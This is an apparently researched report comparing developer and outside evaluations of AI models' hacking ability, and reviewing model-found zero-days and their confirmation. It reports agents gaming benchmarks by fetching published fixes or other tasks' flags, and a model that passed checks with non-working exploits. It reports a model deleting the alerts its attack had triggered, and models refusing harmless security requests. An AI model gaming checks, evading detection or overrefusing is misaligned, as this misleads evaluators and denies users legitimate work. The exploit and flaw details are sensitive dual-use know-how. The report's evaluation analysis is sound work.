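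Models can now work on a single task for much longer. GPT-4 apparently ran out of context after about 20 actions. OpenAI trained a later coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to compress its history whenever its context window fills up, so that it can work "over millions of tokens in a single task", according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI credited this ability for better results in cybersecurity, but still rated the model below High. The model also differed from its predecessors in other ways, so OpenAI's results do not show how much of the gain came from longer runs.

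#### Specialised agents and human experts

XBOW has separate agents for different kinds of flaw and a coordinator that decides where to send them, much like the Illinois team's planner and specialists in 2024. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tried to measure what this adds. They built five web applications containing 118 flaws in total and tested six leading models on them. The models found 4% to 8% of the flaws when simply told to look for vulnerabilities, and 10% to 19% when given professional security tools. Agents that each specialised in one family of flaws and followed a tester's methods found more than half of the flaws in a family.

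The gain is hard to state exactly because the last figure is a different kind of average from the other two. The researchers were also promoting their own security models, and they ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, which probably lowered its scores. But the Illinois results also showed a gain.

A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always work better. Turtayev and colleagues tried a method that explores several branches at once and found that it did no better than their plain agent. They also claimed to beat EnIGMA, a more complex system, but the comparison favors them because they dropped 15 of the 100 InterCode tasks, while EnIGMA's score of 72% counts all 100. If none of EnIGMA's successes were among those 15, it solved 85% of the rest.

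Sometimes an outside team gets more out of a model because a human expert helps it. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, Arizona State University, 2026) describes an agent that spent two days failing to get past one of the Linux kernel's protections. A human expert then saw a way round it, and the agent completed the rest of the exploit. An outside team's result may therefore depend on skills that the model doesn't have, and a developer would be right not to credit the model with them.

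#### Automatic checking

Heelan had to pick out o3's correct reports himself. Naptime checked for a crash instead, and XBOW has programs that test each exploit before the system reports it. Bajaj and colleagues also found that running the target program to test each suspicion greatly reduced false reports, though they based this on experience rather than a controlled experiment.

Capture-the-flag tasks have a built-in automatic check, so developers had this advantage in their own tests too. The check therefore can't explain why outside teams did better on the same tasks.

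#### Choice of task

Outside teams can choose tasks that suit the model, whereas developers choose tasks that are relevant to a threshold and easy to score. The Big Sleep team at Google Project Zero chose variant analysis because it suited the model, XBOW chose websites, and Heelan chose a piece of code that he could fit into a prompt.

How much the tester tells the model affects its score, even on the same target. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), GPT-5.5 working in Codex scored 31.7% on simulated company networks with three attempts and no hints, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. The second figure may better represent an attacker who already knows something about a network.

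#### Refusals and further training

Refusals should make outsiders' results worse than a developer's. A developer can test a version of the model that rarely refuses, while most outsiders have to use the released version. Dahiya and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 refused in two or three of every five runs, and they had to leave it out of their best set-up because it kept stopping partway. Models also refuse some harmless requests. Bhatt and colleagues found that a version of Meta's Code Llama refused 70% of questions that only sounded malicious.

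Developers can also train a model further before they test it, which outsiders generally cannot do with a closed model. OpenAI trained a version of its downloadable gpt-oss model on hacking tasks. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, that version came within three percentage points of o3 on one set of challenges, and OpenAI still placed it below its High capability level. So a developer that works to draw out a model's abilities does not always find a large hidden one.

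#### Time

Outside teams may do better because they have months to experiment while a developer has a release date to meet, but the evidence for this is thin. Turtayev and colleagues' scores rose steadily over several weeks of work on the agent, and Project Zero had been building Naptime for about a year. But XBOW needed only days with GPT-5 because it had already built its scaffold. Time spent on the scaffold before a model exists may matter more than time spent with the model. Irregular did not say how long it had GPT-5 before release.

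A developer can also keep testing after release. Google found a significant increase in Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to assist cyberattacks and responded by testing more often, according to *Gemini 2.5*. None of the models in those extra tests reached the critical level.

### Which outside teams?

Outside teams do not get more out of models in general, but those that do are more likely to be heard about. A developer usually publishes one assessment of a model, while anyone who can pay for access may test it after release. If a hundred groups try and three do much better than the developer, those three will publish and the press will cover them, while most of the others will go unnoticed. Even if developers were as good as the average outsider at drawing out a model's skills, most of the news would still be about outsiders beating them.

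In hindsight, it is easy to find outside teams that got less out of a model. Meta's researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a score of 0.05 on tests that it could pass completely, and Dahiya and colleagues got single-digit percentages from some of the strongest models of 2026. These results should not reassure developers much, because the attackers who matter are also the ones who get the most out of a model. By 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* was reporting the success rate of whichever scaffold had done best on its hardest tests.

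### Scores that are too high

Tests can also overstate a model's skill, and the people trying hardest to raise a score are the most likely to be misled this way. The easy crash in Meta's memory tests, for example, added 0.21 to GPT-4 Turbo's best score but only 0.02 to Gemini 1.5 Pro's, so it also made GPT-4 Turbo look clearly better when the two were about equal.

Leaked answers are harder to detect. Turtayev and colleagues suspected a leak when an agent running on GPT-3.5 got stuck and submitted flags from other tasks. They then told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven took only a turn or two, which suggested to the researchers that those tasks were easy. But in another run the agent went to a web address that appeared only in a different task. They concluded that OpenAI's training data probably included part of the task set, and that this might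 explain why GPT models started from a higher baseline than Gemini.

Removing those nine tasks would hardly change the result. If the full agent had solved all nine, its score on the rest would be

(81 - 9) / (85 - 9) = 95%

This correction removes only the flags that the agent could produce on demand. A model that had read a published solution might remember the method without remembering the flag, and its score would still be too high. But remembered solutions could not explain GPT-4o's rise from 26 tasks to 79, because the model had the same memory in both set-ups.

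Automatic checks can fail too. In XBOW's tests, GPT-5 occasionally produced a cross-site scripting exploit that did not work but passed the check. De Moor and Ziegler attributed this to the model's creativity and said they needed to update the checks.

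## What have outside teams found with released models since 2025?

Leaked answers and faulty checks can inflate a test score, but they can't produce a previously unknown flaw that a software maintainer confirms and fixes. In May 2025, a single such flaw made news. By October 2026, two university groups alone had received more than 40 CVE numbers for flaws they found with the help of language models.

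### Eighteen real flaws in a competition

In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Each team had built a system to find flaws in open-source software, prove they existed and repair them. The rules banned human interaction during the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

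DARPA had planted 63 flaws in real programs totalling 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), as DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. (Some press reports of the final give 77% and 61%, because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws.)

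The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, at least one per team. The semifinal had produced only one, the SQLite bug that DARPA (2024) announced. Part of the increase came from searching more software, since the final covered 28 code repositories and the semifinal five, but the number of unplanted flaws per repository also roughly tripled.

Twelve of the 18 flaws were in Java programs and six were in C programs. The systems wrote fixes for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws, which is good evidence that it was real. DARPA was still reporting the flaws to maintainers when it announced the results.

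It is hard to say how much of this language models did. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, but only $82,000 of that went on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Much of the rest presumably paid for fuzzing and other established methods. Andrew Carney, who ran the competition for DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that the teams had used language models "alongside traditional dynamic and static analysis techniques". DARPA credited Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with donating access to their models but did not say which models found which flaws, so the result can't be compared with a particular system card.

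One objection to Heelan's o3 experiment was that an expert had to pick the correct report out of many false ones. That objection doesn't apply to the competition's final, where no expert could step in to do this. A typical success, such as proving or repairing a vulnerability, cost about $152.

### Browser engines and the Linux kernel

Hwiwon Lee of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is the first author of two 2026 studies that show what newer models can do. The first, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), collected 344 known flaws in three very large programs: the Linux kernel and the engines that run JavaScript in Chrome (V8) and Firefox (SpiderMonkey). Google had paid the original finders of the V8 flaws more than $1.5 million in bounties.

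For each flaw, the agent received the source code, the names of the files to examine, the type of flaw and the type of crash to aim for. It then had 90 minutes to write an input that triggered the flaw, and was not allowed to use fuzzing. This is easier than an open-ended search, because the agent knows that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, but harder than exploiting a one-day from its CVE description, because the agent is not told what the mistake is.

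| Model | V8, of 103 | SpiderMonkey, of 104 | Linux, of 137 | All 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 | 106 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 26 | 72 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 | 54 | 31% |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 flaws and solved 73% of the others. GPT-5.5 solved 60% of the tasks it finished, but the ones Opus 4.6 finished were probably easier. The researchers didn't use a newer Claude model because Anthropic's safeguards blocked the tasks for anyone outside its verification programme.

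Rohlf had complained in 2024 that GPT-4 could look up exploits on the web, and these tests had the same problem. In earlier runs with internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the Linux tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 105. According to the logs, the agents had opened the exact fix for a flaw or downloaded the original input that triggered it. The researchers then cut off internet access and rejected inputs that worked only with administrator rights when an ordinary user should have been able to trigger the flaw. GPT-5.5's score fell to 106 and GPT-5.4's to 72. GPT-5.5 still solved more than three quarters of the Linux tasks offline, though some of the published fixes may have been in its training data.

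The grading method mattered even more. GPT-5.5 would have scored 58 on V8 if the researchers had counted every crash, and 18 under a common stricter rule that counts a crash only if the official fix eliminates it completely. The researchers instead had a language model compare how the flawed, fixed and newest versions of the program behaved, and they checked its verdicts by hand, which gave a score of 49. Many published scores use one of the cruder rules.

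The researchers ran every input on the newest version, where a crash could mean that the agent had hit a flaw nobody had fixed. These runs also revealed two unknown flaws in V8 and one in SpiderMonkey that someone else had already reported. One of the V8 flaws was an overflow in the handling of very large whole numbers. It let a script escape the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain damage to V8's memory, and the researchers developed it into an exploit that could run any code. Google fixed both V8 flaws, paying the researchers $20,000 for this one and no bounty for the other. The researchers did not say which model had produced the input that triggered either flaw.

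None of the OpenAI tests of GPT-4o or o3 described earlier were similar to this one. OpenAI has since adopted SEC-bench Pro to test its newest models, including GPT-5.6.

### Windows components without source code

In the other study, Lee and colleagues built SLYP, the agent that works on compiled Windows programs. They have used it to find 39 flaws that they describe as zero-days, 31 in background services and eight in kernel drivers. To exploit these flaws, an attacker would already need to be running a program on the machine, and could use most of them to gain more control over it.

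In most of the service flaws, as in the one that o3 found in ksmbd, two requests arrive at once and one frees memory that the other is still using. SLYP first reads approximate source code, which a decompiler reconstructs from the compiled program, and reports any suspected flaws. It then writes a small program to trigger each flaw, runs it under a debugger on a test machine, and revises it until the service crashes.

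The researchers tried six models in SLYP. On their benchmark, finding flaws hardly separated the models, but proving them did.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found, of 64 | False positives | Cases proved by a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64 | 3 | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 5 | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59 | 3 | 37.5% |
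| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 7 | 12.5% |

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools, a claim the Illinois studies of 2024 did not quite test. This study compared language models with an existing tool designed specifically for this type of flaw, which the researchers rebuilt and improved. At its best, the tool found 35 of the 64 functions, with 216 false positives, and even the weakest language model did better.

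Finding all 64 flaws is less impressive than it looks, because the list consists of flaws that the study's agents had found and the researchers had confirmed, plus some that other people had reported. A flaw that every agent missed would probably not be on it. The researchers also kept the best of three runs for each component.

The 39 flaws are unusually well confirmed. Microsoft gave 23 of them CVE numbers and paid $203,000 in bounties. It confirmed another 13 without giving them CVE numbers and merged two into fixes for other flaws. Somebody else had already reported the last one, so it was not a zero-day in the usual sense. People chose the services to attack and checked every report by hand before sending it to Microsoft.

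It is less clear which models helped find the flaws. Fifteen of the CVE numbers date from 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 or Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Earlier models probably helped find those fifteen, but the paper doesn't name them.

### Where experts still stepped in

In October 2026, Bajaj and colleagues at Arizona State University reported using ordinary released models to look for flaws in a wide range of targets. In the Linux kernel, they used Claude Opus 4.6 and a fuzzer to produce about 200 distinct crashes. More than 20 of the underlying bugs have received CVE numbers so far.

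One of these flaws had been in the kernel since January 2022, in code that lets a computer treat several network connections as one. To broadcast a message, this code sends a copy over every connection except the last, where it sends the original and then frees it. If someone adds a connection partway through, the code can treat two connections in a row as the last and use the message again after freeing it.

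Years of fuzzing had missed this bug because a fuzzer would combine the two pieces of code involved only by chance. The agent worked out which functions were related and pointed the fuzzer at them. After the crash, the agent spent several hours finding the cause and wrote a program that proved it. The fix changed one line. Google paid the researchers $10,000 for a working exploit, which the agent had needed a human expert's help to finish.

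The researchers also used Opus 4.6 on the core of Apple's operating systems. The model found a reversed size check directly below a comment that described the check correctly. Apple shipped the mistake in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026. Another flaw, CVE-2026-28982, had been there for over a decade, and an attacker could trigger it over a network. To prove it, the agent had to write its own version of one side of a complicated network protocol.

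The agents created much more work for people when they tested web applications. They reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 applications and ran a proof of each one. A second round of agents discarded half of the reports, and the researchers still found many false positives among the rest. In one, the attacker would have needed to be a developer who already had the organisation's credentials. In another, one user could see another user's data, but both were supposed to see it. Flaws like these are harder to confirm than memory errors, which show up as crashes, because the reviewer has to know what the application is meant to allow.

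### From a flaw to a working exploit

In January 2026, Heelan took two steps he had not taken in his o3 experiment, exploiting a flaw and automating the checking. For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026), he used an easier target than the kernel, a small program called QuickJS that runs JavaScript. An agent he had built on Claude Opus 4.5 had already found an unknown flaw in it. He then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits for this flaw in six scenarios, with different protections switched on and different goals, such as opening a command shell or writing a file.

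The agents produced more than 40 different exploits and solved most of the challenges in under an hour. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Heelan ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, or about $30 with Opus 4.5.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file even though Heelan had turned on several modern protections and removed every file-handling function from QuickJS. This took just over three hours and about $50, but Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he put the real cost at closer to $150.

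He used tests to check whether the exploits worked, rather than judging them himself. For example, QuickJS normally cannot open a network connection, so one test checked for a connection that could exist only if the exploit had worked. He published the code and the results, so anyone can repeat the experiment.

Heelan cautioned that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex. He also noted that the agents got past the protections by combining known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, and found no new ways to defeat them.

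These limits help explain why Bajaj and colleagues still needed an expert for the Linux kernel, even with a newer version of Opus. They observed that the agent tried public techniques one after another and had to see an unsuitable one fail before ruling it out, while an expert could do so in advance. Trial and error works better when attempts take little effort and failures are informative, as in QuickJS, than when the kernel kills the process every time.

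OpenAI's 2025 definition of its High threshold includes automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Heelan's agents did both for one real program, with no human help once he had built them, and came much closer to meeting that definition than o3 had in 2025. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model than GPT-5.2, below High. Whether GPT-5.2 reached High depends largely on whether a flaw in a small interpreter is "operationally relevant", and on how well the result would carry over to larger programs, which Heelan did not test.

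He thought the developers' tests could not answer this either, because capture-the-flag tasks, artificial targets and old vulnerabilities are weak evidence of whether a model can find and exploit zero-days in hard targets. He asked developers to use billions of tokens to attack software such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish the number of exploits even if it was zero.

Heelan expected that an attacker's ability to develop exploits would soon depend more on how many tokens the attacker could buy than on how many hackers it employed. He was less sure about the later stages of an attack, such as moving through a victim's network. In those stages, an agent can't try thousands of things in private first, and one wrong move may get it caught. His experiment provides little evidence about the cyber ranges that developers use to test those stages.

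### Which finds have been confirmed?

The credibility of a zero-day claim depends on evidence that someone other than the finder accepted it. A CVE number is fairly good evidence, and a patch or a bounty is better, because the software's owner has to spend time or money on it.

| Find | Model | What people did | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge | Not named | Built the systems; no help during the final | Maintainers had found one independently |
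| Two flaws in V8 | Not named | Set the tasks; exploited one flaw | Both patched; one $20,000 bounty |
| 39 flaws in Windows | Not named for each flaw | Chose targets; checked every report | 23 CVEs; $203,000 in bounties |
| About 200 crashes in the Linux kernel | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ran the fuzzer; helped with the exploit | More than 20 CVEs; one $10,000 bounty |
| Flaws in Apple's operating systems | Claude Opus 4.6 | Chose modules and types of flaw | At least one patch and one CVE |
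| One flaw in QuickJS | Claude Opus 4.5 | Built the agents and the checks | Published code and exploits |

Dahiya and colleagues also wrote that they had discovered "100+ zero day vulnerabilities" in open-source projects, including Kubernetes Dashboard and Rundeck. They said they had reported the flaws to the projects' owners, but they gave no CVE numbers or descriptions and did not say whether any owner had confirmed a flaw. They were also promoting their own security models. The claim may be partly true, but reported vulnerabilities are not always real, as one maintainer had found the year before.

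### The cost to maintainers

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that is built into cars, medical devices and much else. In 2025 his team received 185 security reports, about twice as many as in 2024. Fewer than 5% of them, or at most nine, described real security problems, he told NPR in a report that KIOS ran as *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*. His team fixed fewer vulnerabilities than in 2024, and he stopped paying bounties.

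Stenberg was convinced that AI had written the bogus reports, though the senders rarely said so. He recognised the style, which used 400 lines where a person would have written 50.

A simple calculation shows how even a fairly good model can produce such reports. Dahiya and colleagues asked several models whether single functions contained a flaw. Of the general-purpose models, OpenAI's Codex 5.3 raised the fewest false alarms. It recognised 82% of the flawed functions and wrongly flagged 15% of the sound ones. Suppose someone runs it on a program with 10,000 functions, 100 of them flawed. It would correctly flag 82 functions and wrongly flag about 1,510, so the share of true reports would be

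82 / (82 + 1,510) = 5%

Most well-tested programs have far fewer flaws than this, so the share of true reports would be even lower. In Heelan's test, 22% of o3's reports were true, but he had chosen code he knew was flawed. Someone who forwards raw reports to a maintainer leaves a volunteer to sort the true ones from the false.

Early in 2026, curl received even more reports, but Stenberg said that "almost all the bad [reports] are now gone". About one in ten described a vulnerability, and most of the others described real bugs that were not security problems. In three months, his team found and fixed more vulnerabilities than in all of 2024 or all of 2025. He also used AI on curl himself, and it flagged more than 100 bugs in code that people and older tools had already examined.

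So the share of reports that described a vulnerability had only about doubled. The other reports changed more, going from nonsense to descriptions of ordinary bugs worth fixing.

Better models are the most likely cause of the improvement. It followed the release of several new models in late 2025, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, linked it to Claude Opus 4.5 in particular. Ending the bounty could also have driven away people hoping for easy money, but this would not explain why the number of reports kept rising or why Linux kernel maintainers noticed a similar improvement.

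Even accurate reports take maintainers time to handle. Stenberg said that most of the effort goes into understanding a report and agreeing that there is a problem, and that writing a fix is usually quick. He worried that maintainers, already "overloaded and understaffed and underpaid", would not keep up as models improve.

Stamos was somewhat reassured that a flaw must still be turned into an exploit, and said that the leading companies' models would refuse to write one. But three months earlier, Heelan had used two such models to produce more than 40 exploits. Stamos was more worried about open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

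### Cheaper models

In spring 2026, open-weight models still seemed far behind. GLM-5 was cheap to run, but it failed so often on SEC-bench Pro that each V8 flaw it solved cost more than $450. GPT-5.5 averaged $19.23 per solved flaw across all three targets.

By August, XBOW thought several cheaper models had passed that point. It named the open-weight GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said these models could now be left to work on a problem for a long time, and that this sometimes let them overtake a more expensive model. Half a year earlier, an open-weight model given a long task "would just get lost".

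CyberScoop published no scores for the cheaper models, and XBOW sells the kind of system that would run them. The Windows study offers some independent support. In that study, GPT-5.4 mini found 59 of the 64 vulnerable functions, but it could prove far fewer flaws than the larger models.

XBOW did give figures for GPT-5.5, which by then was no longer OpenAI's best model. GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's tests, compared with 40% for GPT-5. It also did better without a website's source code than GPT-5 did with it, which matters because attackers usually can't read the code of a company's website. XBOW found that interacting with the live site helped the models more than reading the source.

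## When did developers begin to report these skills before outsiders found them?

In November 2025, OpenAI warned that its models would soon be much better at hacking, while it still rated all of them below High. Until then, outsiders had usually been the first to show that a released model could do more than its system card suggested. In April 2026, Anthropic went further and reported thousands of zero-days found with a model that few people outside the company could use, so outsiders now had to ask whether a developer was claiming too much.

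### OpenAI's warning

OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, but said in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It repeated the warning three weeks later, on 10 December, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Scores on its capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High.

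OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the driving force was the models' ability to work for long periods (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). He also thought any defended network would easily catch the brute-force attacks this made possible. OpenAI did not say when it expected its first model with a High cybersecurity risk rating.

Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and saw no such jump, finding it about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so. The model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. But Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction, the model's way of compressing its history, whereas OpenAI let the model fill as many as ten context windows. OpenAI therefore probably drew out more of the model's ability than Irregular did.

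OpenAI first gave its warning about two months before Heelan published his QuickJS experiment, in which GPT-5.2 wrote working exploits in all six scenarios. OpenAI had predicted the general trend, though not that result.

### The first model treated as High

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless called it the first model that "hits 'high'".

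OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill and set a passing threshold for each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex for consistency on 34 flaws from CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. The model received neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. It succeeded in 90% of single attempts, though OpenAI's experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward. The Illinois researchers had also withheld descriptions when they tested GPT-4 on a different set of 15 flaws in April 2024, and it exploited one of them in five attempts.

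| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, single attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range scenarios solved in 16 attempts | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The two models scored almost the same on CVE-Bench. They were three percentage points apart, or about three attempts out of 102, as OpenAI made three attempts at each of 34 tasks. Yet OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High on consistency, the skill this test is supposed to measure. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

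The cyber ranges are better evidence of a real change. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and exploit the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key that OpenAI had accidentally exposed in a log and used it to delete the alerts its attack had set off. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed that scenario.

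None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at finding vulnerabilities. Its score on professional capture-the-flag tasks matched its predecessor's, and it did slightly worse in Irregular's tests of vulnerability research. Irregular ran the older model in a different scaffold, so small differences in those results mean little. The rating changed mainly because the new model was better at carrying an attack through to the end. When OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* that GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable in cybersecurity but below High, it did not mean that the model was poor at finding flaws.

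OpenAI considered top marks on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. Capture-the-flag tasks have scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the ranges lack much of the monitoring and clutter of a real network.

On 1 September 2026, less than seven months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. By OpenAI's account, the three tests it used in February could not establish even the lower High level, so they could not have established Critical.

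### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic based its warnings largely on flaws its models had found in real software. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Claude Opus 4.6 found hundreds of bugs in open-source software, and in March 2026 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped fixes for vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic reported these skills about half a year before the Arizona State researchers, who in October reported the Linux and Apple flaws they had found with the same model.

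Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. In the system card, it attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software.

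The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three examples of flaws that maintainers had already patched. A 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine running it crash that machine. FFmpeg contained a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several vulnerabilities to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days, nearly all without human steering.

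Anthropic also published a count of working exploits. Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model managed two, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. That gap is far too large to blame on noise. In January, Heelan had asked developers to attack targets like Firefox and publish such counts.

But the same essay called the published results a "highlight reel", because Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model flagged sound code. The three examples show that Mythos Preview can find serious flaws, but not how many false reports it also produces.

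### Were the flaws real, and how serious were they?

Anthropic answered part of that question on 22 May in a second post titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. (These words describe how bad a single flaw is and have nothing to do with OpenAI's thresholds for models.) Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202:

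- 1,094 were real, and the reviewers agreed that they were high or critical (62.4%).
- 493 were real but less serious (28.1%).
- 165 were not valid (9.4%).

So over 90% were real, but the reviewers lowered the severity of nearly a third of the real ones. Anthropic estimated that almost 3,900 of the 6,202 would turn out to be high or critical, which is simply

6,202 × 0.624 = 3,870

This estimate holds only if the findings that reviewers had reached by May were typical of the rest.

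In April, Anthropic had said that contractors who checked 198 reports agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. In the May sample, the model's exact rating can have been confirmed for at most 69% of the real flaws (1,094 out of 1,587), because the others were all downgraded to below "high". The May sample is the better guide because it is larger, though the two samples may have covered different mixes of severity.

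Maintainers gave even lower severity ratings. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen reported that experts had downgraded 88% of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated critical, but did not say how many flaws that included.

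By 2 November, the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks the project gave these totals for Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review (included in the 5,087) | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

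The 94.2% includes flaws already reported by others and flaws that the maintainers would probably never fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure of impact. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had objected in June that hardly anything was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic explained that maintainers were overloaded and that many were still within the 90 days they normally get to fix a flaw.

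Garrity also questioned the confirmation rate because Anthropic's public ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed flaws (202). Those counts don't support his doubt, because Anthropic also withdraws entries when it edits their details or learns that a flaw was already known, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But Garrity was right that the dashboard's count of patched findings (421) did not match the ledger's (202). In November, Anthropic lowered three totals after discovering that many findings it had reported duplicated other findings of its own.

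He also noticed that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. An earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), described an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. So outsiders sometimes found a flaw before Anthropic did, even when Anthropic was the first to announce the skill.

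The ledger is meant to help settle such questions. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full report, and releases the report later. Changing even one word of the report would produce a different hash, so anyone can check that Anthropic had written that exact text by the time it published the hash. This can prove priority, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that the earlier dates Anthropic lists from its own records are correct.

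#### Two maintainers

Stenberg, who leads curl, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. He told Elektroniktidningen that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. But other AI tools had already helped his team remove two or three hundred bugs, so there may have been little left to find.

The maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, had a very different experience. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes signing up for a free scanning service that Anthropic announced in October and receiving 372 reports two weeks later. Each came with an input that reproduced the problem. He tested them all and found no false positives. If the reports are a fair sample of what the scanner produces for this program, its false-positive rate is probably below 1%, since a higher rate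 would usually have produced at least one false positive among the 372 reports.

Previous AI scanning can't fully explain the difference from curl, because pancake had also fixed everything an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year. A more likely reason is that Anthropic's scaffold built the program, ran it with a memory-error detector and verified each finding before sending it. He attributed much of the result to that scaffold and to a prompt he had prepared using an OpenAI model. radare2 may also have had more flaws, since it has over a million lines of code and is mostly one person's hobby.

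The fixes Anthropic proposed were less impressive. They often treated the symptom rather than the cause, or missed similar bugs nearby. He fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days, with help from AI agents. He eventually collected around 1,500 findings, including duplicates, by following up the original reports. His account is strong evidence that the bugs were real, but he did not publish his own severity ratings.

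### Did developers see it coming?

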